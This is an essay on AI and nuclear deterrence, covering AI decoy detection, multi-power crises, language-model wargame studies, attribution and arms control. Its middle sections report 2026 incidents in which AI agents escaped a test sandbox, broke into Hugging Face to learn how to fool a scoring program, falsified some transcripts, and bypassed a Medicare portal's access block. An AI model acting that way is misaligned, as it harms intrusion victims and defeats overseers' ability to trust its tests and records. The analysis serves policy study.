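The Arms Control Association's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of Edward Geist's 2023 book, quotes several writers who expect AI to expose hidden forces. Paul Bracken suggests that combining data from many kinds of sensors could finally provide "splendid situational awareness". Geist disagrees because, as Karadeniz (2025) explains in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he thinks the problem of reasoning under uncertainty makes total awareness impossible. He also describes "fog-of-war machines", systems that use deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy. Lonergan (2025) notes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that such deception might preserve nuclear deterrence.

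Suppose a state has 20 launchers and 180 decoys, and an attacker's AI classifies 95 per cent of each correctly. It identifies 19 of the launchers and mistakes nine decoys for real ones. The attacker would waste some warheads on the nine decoys and, more seriously, could lose a city to the launcher its AI missed. The attacker could fire at all 200 objects instead, but that would take about seven times as many warheads, and the defender could then build more decoys.

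The weak point in Geist's reply is that Pimpale describes a large AI gap, in which the leader might improve at spotting decoys faster than its rival improves at making them. But the hiding side still has the easier task, because it knows where its missiles are and needs only a few of them to survive.

Deception can also be dangerous in a crisis. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) opens with the film *WarGames*, in which an AI shows a nonexistent Soviet attack on the screens of an American command centre. If fog-of-war machines can hide real missiles, they might also make a government see missiles that don't exist. A third state could use such a machine to set two others against each other.

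### When one tool threatens every arsenal

A satellite whose orbit reaches as far north as Russia's missile fields also passes over China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, even if its owner built it to watch only one country. Software that recognises one country's launchers needs new examples to recognise another's, but retraining it is far cheaper than building a second satellite network. Such a system could therefore alarm all of its owner's nuclear-armed rivals, even if the owner honestly says that it is meant for only one of them.

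The smallest arsenals would probably become unreliable first. The table shows what share of a state's January 2026 stockpile must survive an attack and get past the defences if the state needs ten warheads to arrive, which is again an invented figure. The table assumes that the United States is the leader and would treat any of the other arsenals as a target, including those of its allies.

| State | Stockpile | Share that must get through |
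|---|---:|---:|
| North Korea | 60 | 17% |
| Israel | 90 | 11% |
| Pakistan | 170 | 5.9% |
| India | 190 | 5.3% |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 4.4% |
| France | 290 | 3.4% |
| China | 620 | 1.6% |
| Russia | 4,400 | 0.2% |

If AI cut every state's share to 4 per cent, the first five would fall below the line while France, China and Russia stayed above it. In practice, the order in which states fell below it would depend on which capabilities the leader improved. Better submarine tracking would threaten Britain before Pakistan, because Britain relies entirely on submarines, while better tracking of road vehicles would threaten Pakistan first. No government could be sure which improvement would come first, so most would have reason to worry early.

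Pimpale says a state lagging in AI has three choices: build more weapons, slow the leader's AI by sabotaging it or disrupting its supplies, or seek a treaty, which the leader has no obvious reason to sign. He considers one leader and one laggard, but several laggards could combine. They could share warnings of an attack, as Russia's help with Chinese missile detection suggests, or promise to retaliate for one another. If the leader had an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming each of two partners, its chance of disarming both would be only 81 per cent. It might then accept limits that neither partner could have obtained alone.

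Such a partnership would be fragile. If the leader disarmed one partner, the other would have to choose between keeping its promise and saving itself. The leader could also try to split them, for instance by assuring Russia that it was watching only China, but it would struggle to prove this while the same satellites passed over both countries. Some states would prefer the leader's protection. An ally might well feel safer if its protector could limit an enemy's retaliation. CNAS recommends that Washington consult its allies about how AI will affect extended deterrence.

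Governments can react to the possibility of a disarming attack without proof that it would work. Pimpale expects governments that fear such an attack to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching on warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider AI's threat to nuclear deterrence a strong reason not to race towards AGI.

### A crisis over North Korea

In a hypothetical crisis, the United States has built a network of radar satellites, AI analysis and orbiting interceptors to counter North Korea's mobile launchers. The satellites also track Chinese launchers. Although the United States does not intend to attack China, planners in Beijing decide that an American first strike might leave them unable to retaliate. They put their silo missiles on permanent alert, ready to launch on warning.

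War then seems close in Korea. The American president believes that North Korea is about to fire and orders a strike with low-yield missiles from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away. Pimpale puts their flight time on a low trajectory at ten minutes. China's warning system could use up four and a half of those minutes, leaving its leaders less than six to judge where the missiles are going, decide what to do and launch their own missiles from the silos.

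Suppose China would lose 80 in a nuclear war with the United States, and 100 in one where the United States disarmed it first. Before the American network existed, China could have absorbed an attack and then retaliated. It would have lost 80 in a real attack whether it fired on the alarm or waited, so it had no reason to fire on an uncertain alarm. The network is aimed at North Korea, but it could also help the United States disarm China. If China waits now, it loses 100 if the alarm is true and nothing if it is false, while firing loses it 80 in either case. China therefore has a reason to launch on warning once its leaders think the chance of a real attack is above 80 per cent.

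Whether they reach 80 per cent depends on their warning system. Before the launch, they thought there was a 20 per cent chance of an American strike on North Korea alone and a 2 per cent chance of one on China. An AI tool now reports that China is the target. If the tool recognises 90 per cent of real attacks on China, but also raises the alarm in 10 per cent of strikes on North Korea alone, the chance that China is under attack is

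(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1) = 47 per cent,

and its leaders should wait. If a better tool recognises 95 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in only 2 per cent of strikes on North Korea, the chance rises to 83 per cent, and they should fire. About one in six of the alarms on which they acted would still be false. The better tool makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more dangerous because people trust it.

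The United States could tell China in advance about a strike on North Korea. It would then have to trust China not to warn North Korea, and China would have to believe the message even though the United States might send the same one before attacking China.

### Human control and different ideas of deterrence

In this example people make the final decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea, which have the smallest arsenals.

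AI Frontiers gives good reasons to expect governments to keep this promise. Political leaders would not want to give up the most important decision they could make, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train a machine on. Of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published to suppliers, none was for a system to make nuclear decisions. Governments might still be tempted to automate because it could make their threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, found some evidence of this effect, even among policymakers. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would have the most reason to automate.

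Even with a promise of human control, AI can shape what the humans see before they decide. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that AI used for early warning and advice will carry its makers' assumptions about deterrence, and that these differ between countries. In the usual Western sense, a state deters by threatening to respond. The Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and covers active steps in peacetime and in war. Russian doctrine combines nuclear, conventional and information measures, and deliberately keeps opponents unsure how and when Russia would retaliate.

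Suppose Russia moves missile launchers and jams some satellites to restrain NATO in a crisis. An American AI system that assumes deterrence means waiting to respond might classify these steps as preparations for an attack. Its advice could lead the United States to raise its alert level, and a Russian system might then treat that as confirming hostile intent. Both systems would be working as designed. Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation and distinguishes it from escalation caused by a malfunction.

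Misreadings can spread when a third state is involved. China would also have to interpret the exchange between Russia and the United States, including whether American preparations against Russia might be meant for China too. Its own system might add a third idea of deterrence, since the usual Chinese term, *weishe*, can mean compelling an opponent as well as dissuading one.

Zatsepina's argument is conceptual. Russia is her only detailed case, and she makes no claim about what AI its nuclear forces use. She acknowledges that AI might help leaders understand an adversary's motives and limits, but thinks this would require a level of trust and openness that rarely exists. That may be too pessimistic about tools a government builds for itself. Without Moscow's cooperation, a system trained on Russian military writing could correct an American adviser who assumed that Russians think like Americans.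 The adviser would still have to trust the system's output during a crisis, with little time to check it.

### AI models playing nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave when they make the decisions themselves as leaders of rival nuclear powers. All the games were two-sided. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

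Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the model whose action had been replaced was told that this was an accident.

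At least one tactical nuclear weapon was used in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached strategic nuclear threats. All-out strategic attacks were much rarer, with only three. Gemini deliberately chose one, and the other two happened when accidents pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme actions it had selected. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

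AI Frontiers says the study found that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". This is misleading, because 95% is the share of games in which a model used a tactical weapon at least once, not the share of decisions.

The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the scoring explains at least part of it. The scoring cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.2 often showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models.

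GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in all eight games with a time limit, compared with 17 per cent of the others, and won six of the eight. A state that expects a rival to reach superintelligence soon may think it faces a similar deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have affected the results. He also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

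Jensen and colleagues used a different method and found that models chose nuclear options far less often. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, each involving one or two states, and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Most of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of answers. The two studies do not contradict each other, because these models were making a single choice from five options, while those in the other study were trying to win a long contest. Together, the studies suggest that the task affects the choice at least as much as the model does.

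The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in charge of a fictional country whose rival has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Some recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English, according to a summary by Jensen and colleagues. A government that tested its AI adviser in one language might therefore get different advice in another.

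Neither of the two larger studies can show how a third player would affect a crisis. Payne leaves crises with several parties to future research. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older experiment in which simulations of eight AI-run countries began with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear use, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. But the experiment used earlier models and different rules from Payne's, so comparing the two does not show whether the extra countries made escalation more likely.

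## The AI agent incidents of 2026: finding out who attacked

A third state can also set two others against each other by attacking one of them anonymously. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn discussed "catalytic war", in which a third country deliberately starts a war between the two major powers. Kobe developed the idea in *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). The broader term "catalytic crisis" refers to a confrontation between two states that a third party sets off, by design or by accident.

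In a typical Cold War example, a third country's submarine fires a missile at an American city and Washington blames Moscow. When Kahn wrote, no third country had a submarine that could do this. Breaking into a foreign computer system takes far less equipment, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, can now do much of the work. During 2026, agents belonging to several American companies broke into other organisations' systems although nobody had told them to. None of these intrusions caused a crisis between governments, but they give some idea of how long it takes to find out who attacked and whether a developer knows what its own systems have done.

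### How the list of suspects grows

As with sabotage, a victim with several capable rivals can blame the wrong one. With n states, any of them could be the attacker and any of the other n − 1 the victim, and the victim could wrongly blame any of the remaining n − 2. The number of possible mistakes is therefore

n(n − 1)(n − 2),

which is zero for two states, six for three and 60 for five.

The same evidence also proves less when there are more suspects. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a government is in a dispute with a rival and initially thinks the rival twice as likely to have attacked as any other capable state. Investigators then find tools that the rival's hackers have used before. Such traces appear in 80 per cent of the rival's attacks and in 20 per cent of attacks by others, who may have copied the tools. If there are k other suspects, the chance that the rival is guilty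 is

(2 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.8 + k × 0.2) = 8 / (8 + k).

If a rival is eight times as likely to be guilty as each other suspect, the probability that it is guilty is 89 per cent with one other suspect but only 62 per cent with five. A frightened government might retaliate against the rival even with five other suspects, and would be wrong more than a third of the time.

States do plant misleading traces. Russian military intelligence used malware to disrupt the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and, according to the British government, tried to disguise itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

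Identifying the AI model behind an attack would not necessarily identify the attacker, because anyone can download an open model, and a thief might be using a closed one. The companies that build the models are suspects too. If any American developer can lose control of an agent, tracing an attack to the United States doesn't show whether the government was involved.

### Nine days at Hugging Face

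Hugging Face is a New York company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its systems. On 16 July the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company did not know which model the attacker had used and had informed law enforcement. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes the days of speculation that followed.

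OpenAI at first treated the intrusion as somebody else's attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July and asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the intrusion, and it had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were the likely source, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended. It told the public on 21 July.

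The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. Three researchers working for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later spent six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages when they should have been unable to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

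The explanation of the agents' purpose changed even after OpenAI had established that the agents were responsible. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had tried to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI could have found the problem sooner. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to the same test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they shut down an internal service that agents had taken over, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

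The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what it had described. They found no evidence that the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems at that time.

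### Twelve weeks in Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the restriction and read non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion.

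Documents later tabled in parliament detail the delays. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review covering billions of past agent runs, and reported it 29 days later. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and government staff noticed the message the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In early September, after OpenAI had recorded the intrusion, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had travelled to California to discuss working together with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

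| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned OpenAI was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent behind the Medicare intrusion had seen patient records, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, says the intrusion may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia's own systems had not detected it.

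Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests in May. It counts Google as at least the fourth large developer, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to admit such an intrusion in 2026. The typical delay could be longer than in these cases, because other incidents may remain undiscovered.

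### Whether logs make attribution easier

Attribution may still be easier for AI agents than for human hackers. A developer usually records what its agents do, often including their written reasoning, and can search these records once it knows what to look for. Victims can also use AI to investigate. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. Once it and OpenAI compared findings, they connected the intrusion to OpenAI in less than a day. By contrast, the United States and Britain did not formally blame Russia for the Olympics attack until October 2020, more than two and a half years later. A company whose agents attacked somebody by accident also has less reason to hide its role than a government that meant to attack.

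The records are not completely reliable, however. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes they saw were small, and they could still work out what had happened. But there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. A hostile government would have less reason to trust such an arrangement, and could point to the falsified transcripts to reject the evidence.

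Cooperation was also unusually easy in July, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, OpenAI was one of its customers, and both were American companies. Disclosure to the Australian government was much slower, though Australia is a US ally. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people quoted by The Straits Times said OpenAI's employees did not realise its AI was responsible until an outside safety group, the Nightingale Collective, found the activity.

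Logs therefore make it easier to establish responsibility once someone knows where to look, but the answer may still come too late in a crisis. The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 lasted four days, less than half the time OpenAI took to recognise its own agents.

### How a government might read an intrusion

Suppose the United States and China are in a confrontation over Taiwan. An American company's AI agent, researching shipping costs, breaks into a Chinese port's computers to find the figures. Chinese investigators see an intruder copying files and collecting passwords, as a state might do before disabling the port. They are unlikely to guess that the intruder was only looking for shipping costs.

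Beijing asks Washington for an explanation. American officials truthfully reply that they did not order an attack and know of no American involvement. The company itself has not yet found out. A week later, evidence shows that the agent was American, and the denial looks like a lie. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but such a channel would not have helped during that week, because nobody in Washington knew that the agent was American.

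Another invented calculation shows how the delay could mislead. China's leaders begin by thinking it equally likely that Washington ordered an attack and that it was an accident, and they ask for the agent's records. They expect an American government to produce them within a week after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. If the records arrive in that time, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to 11 per cent. If they don't, it rises to 82 per cent. But if a company normally needs nine days to find out what its agents did, nobody could produce the records within a week even after an accident. The missing records would then be no evidence of guilt, and China's leaders, having overestimated how much a developer knows about its systems, should stay at 50 per cent.

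A third country could become involved without doing anything. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents stored data and relayed traffic through accounts on other companies' services. If the port's intruder had used a server in Japan, Beijing might have suspected Tokyo first. That would have been a catalytic crisis nobody planned. Russia could also provoke one on purpose by imitating an American agent. A government that did attack could blame a company's malfunctioning AI, an excuse that becomes more believable with each real accident.

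The crisis simulations described earlier do not test this problem. Payne's games had only two players, so neither could blame a third state. A player also always knew when an accident had changed its own action, whereas OpenAI did not know in July. The older experiment had eight AI-run countries, but it did not test whether the models could identify an unknown attacker.

### Companies that act without orders

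Private control of frontier AI weakens the nuclear comparison most in cases like these. If a missile left a Russian silo, an American president might not know why, but would know which government to hold responsible. An AI company can cause an international incident before its own government knows about it. Under the customary rules of state responsibility, a government does not normally answer for a private company's actions unless it directed or controlled them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed his "extreme concern" about the Medicare intrusion to Altman. A Chinese leader might be less willing to distinguish an American AI company from the US government, particularly if the company also sold its systems to the Pentagon. American leaders might be just as suspicious of a Chinese company.

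Threatening retaliation also cannot deter an attack that nobody decided to make, but people did decide how to run the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to describing the intrusion as an AI acting on its own, since people at OpenAI chose to switch off certain safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, emphasises how little direction the agents needed. The two points are compatible. Fines or legal liability could make companies test more carefully, even though no threat would influence an agent that had already escaped.

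A foreign government would usually have to rely on the company's home government to impose such penalties. It could threaten the home government to make it regulate more strictly, but deterrence also requires assuring a state that it won't be punished if it holds back. A government gains less by holding back if a rival may still retaliate for a company's accident.

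## Arms control and crisis channels for more than two powers

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow gave each other some of this assurance through arms control, meaning agreements that limit weapons or reduce the risk that they will be used. The agreements that restricted long-range nuclear forces all had two parties. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and no government has yet worked out a version for three powers.

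### What the two-party agreements did

In the Cuban missile crisis, a message between the American and Soviet leaders could take half a day to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline to reduce the danger of a nuclear war starting through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack, as Woolf (2026) explains in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*. A third state soon gave them a reason to use it. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* during the 1967 Middle East war, Washington sent aircraft towards the ship and explained the flights to Moscow over the hotline.

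Limits on weapons came later. The agreements of the 1970s capped missile launchers but not warheads, so both superpowers kept adding warheads to their missiles. Treaties from the 1980s onwards cut deployed weapons. Woolf notes that these cuts coincided with better relations, so the treaties may have reflected a willingness to disarm more than they created it.

New START took effect in 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved missiles. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. If a state had secretly put extra warheads on one in ten of its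 missiles, ten random checks would have caught it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Inspectors could check things they were not allowed to see. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

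Much of New START had stopped working before it expired. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry removed the legal ceilings and each side's promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. If a state has 300 missiles that can each carry between one and four warheads, a rival relying on satellite images alone can tell only that the total is between 300 and 1,200 warheads, and a cautious rival will plan for 1,200.

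### Where the three governments stand

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a good idea, but Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, finds no sign that the two governments discussed it further. Putin did not offer to resume data exchanges, so Washington would have had to rely largely on its own intelligence to check Russia's compliance.

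Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. On 19 November 2026 he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, said in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

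China has long said that it will join arms control talks only after the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi left this condition out of his statement in Shenzhen, but after the summit the Chinese state media article *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) still described three-way negotiations as neither fair nor realistic at this stage. The omission is therefore weak evidence that Beijing's policy has changed.

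Russia's terms are no easier to meet, because it wants any new agreement to cover Britain and France. Putin called the three-way format "useful and substantive", and it gives Russia equal standing with two much larger economies. That would be a reason for Moscow to keep meeting even if the talks produce no limits.

### Why a third party makes agreement harder

Russia, the United States and China hold nuclear warheads in a ratio of roughly seven to six to one. China would not want to make that ratio permanent. Under equal ceilings, either the United States would give up more than four-fifths of its stockpile or China could expand its own to six times its current size. Even with equal stockpiles, each state would face two others that together had twice as many warheads as it did.

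A state that cuts its arsenal to satisfy one rival can also expose itself to the other. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese respond to his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. By SIPRI's estimates, that would leave the United States with 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times China's 620 but well under half of Russia's 4,400. The United States could make the cut only if Russia made one too, so Russia could block a bargain between the other two. Trump may not see the problem this way, because he has described the American arsenal as the larger one. The New Indian Express' *Trump, Putin and Xi conclude historic trilateral talks in China* quotes him putting it at about 4,000 and Russia's at 3,800.

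A group of n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of states. If the states rely on separate channels, each pair needs its own hotline. If every state also inspected every other 18 times a year, as New START allowed, there would be 18n(n − 1) inspections a year.

| States | Pairs that need a channel | Inspections a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 108 |
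| 5 | 10 | 360 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,296 |

A shared communications network would need only one connection for each state. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is developing one called CATALINK. Every government would have to trust the equipment, and some might worry that others could see whom they were contacting. A network also can't make anyone answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

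Political disputes have interrupted nuclear talks more often than equipment failures have. The United States broke off its dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China held one meeting on nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023 and declined another, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Suppose each pair of states has an 80 per cent chance of going a year without a dispute serious enough to stop talks. If the disputes are independent and any one of them halts the whole negotiation, three states (three pairs) have a 51 per cent chance of an uninterrupted year, and five states (ten pairs) have an 11 per cent chance.

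China also has more to lose from openness. Because its force relies partly on concealment, a data exchange that would do Russia little harm could help an attacker find much of China's arsenal. China would have to worry about who else received the data, since India would find it as useful as the United States would.

### Four alternatives

Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, call two-party agreements "structurally inadequate" now that China is becoming a third nuclear superpower. They cite the old projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, but their argument also holds at 1,000, because a treaty between the United States and Russia cannot reassure either country about China's arsenal the way a treaty among all three could.

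The difficulty is deciding what to offer China in return for less secrecy and a smaller force than it could otherwise build. One possibility is limits on missile defence, which would address complaints from both China and Russia and would not require agreement on a ratio between arsenals. But Trump would have to restrict Golden Dome and accept more exposure to North Korean missiles.

Parallel two-party deals would keep one dispute from ending every negotiation. The United States could renew limits with Russia while discussing less ambitious measures with China. Woolf warns that limits with Russia might slow the American response to China. Naval negotiators faced the same problem in 1930, when Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their smaller warships but France and Italy refused to join. The London Naval Treaty let a member exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding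 threatened its security.

A nuclear version might let the United States and Russia each add one warhead for every Chinese warhead above 1,000. If China built up to 1,200, it would have 200 warheads above the threshold and face up to 400 more from the other two. This could discourage China from exceeding 1,000, or convince it that the other two were acting together against it. The rule would also let Russia build more warheads in response to a Chinese force aimed mainly at the United States.

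Unequal ceilings also have a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. Japan accepted a lower ceiling partly because the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The treaty restrained battleship building, but competition moved to cruisers. Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China could raise the same objection to a permanently smaller nuclear force, but a ceiling high enough to satisfy China might authorise the build-up that the United States wants to stop.

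Negotiators could reduce the inequality by limiting silos instead of warheads. The United States has about 450 silos for intercontinental missiles, and China has built about 320 new ones, so the two are much closer in silos than in warheads. Each side could also count the other's silos by satellite. But such a limit would leave out China's mobile launchers and America's submarines, and each side might move its warheads to those.

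Rules of conduct avoid the problem of ratios. Woolf wants the nuclear powers to begin by reissuing past statements on the dangers of unrestrained competition and recommitting to reducing risks. In her paper on the four options, she recommends talks between leaders, backed by groups of experts who work out practical measures. Launch notification is the obvious candidate for such a measure. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce tests of long-range missiles in advance, and Russia and China made a similar agreement in 2009. The United States and China have no such agreement, though China warned Washington before a test over the Pacific in September 2024.

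Notification could prevent a government from mistaking a test for an attack and reveals little about where a country hides its missiles, but it would not stop anyone from building more. General statements are even weaker. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Rules of conduct are still the most likely of the four to succeed soon, because China can accept them without first settling how large its arsenal should be.

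### The American–Chinese AI dialogue

The United States and China have begun their AI talks with this kind of measure. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a meeting just before Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had held similar talks with China in Geneva in 2024. At the September summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

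The announcement left the practical details open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. These questions matter, given how slowly news of the Medicare intrusion reached Australia's prime minister.

Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. In its account, China said only that the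 two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

The agreement would go further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the new version does not say whether a person must approve each attack or only the whole operation. An officer who approves an operation in the morning may have little control over what an AI system attacks that afternoon.

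Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The hotline showed that rivals can compete and still want to avoid accidents, but Beijing has little reason to accept limits on AI that it thinks will preserve an American lead.

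Perry World House has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept where AI and nuclear weapons meet. It doubts that Cold War treaties can be a model for three nuclear peers, but thinks concern about AI has increased willingness to cooperate. It also considers two common objections exaggerated. The first is that AI changes too quickly, but armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement need not be out of date within months. The second is that companies develop the technology, but this means some of the standards and tests an agreement could use are already public.

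The first answer is persuasive for nuclear command systems, which governments replace over many years, but less so for AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no army had adopted them, and a company can deploy a new model on the day it finishes training.

### States outside a two-party agreement

The incident channel connects only two governments. Australia, which was a victim of an American AI agent in 2026, is not part of it, and neither is Russia. If an unknown agent broke into a Russian power company, Moscow would have to ask Washington, Beijing and perhaps several other governments about it separately, and each would have to ask its own companies.

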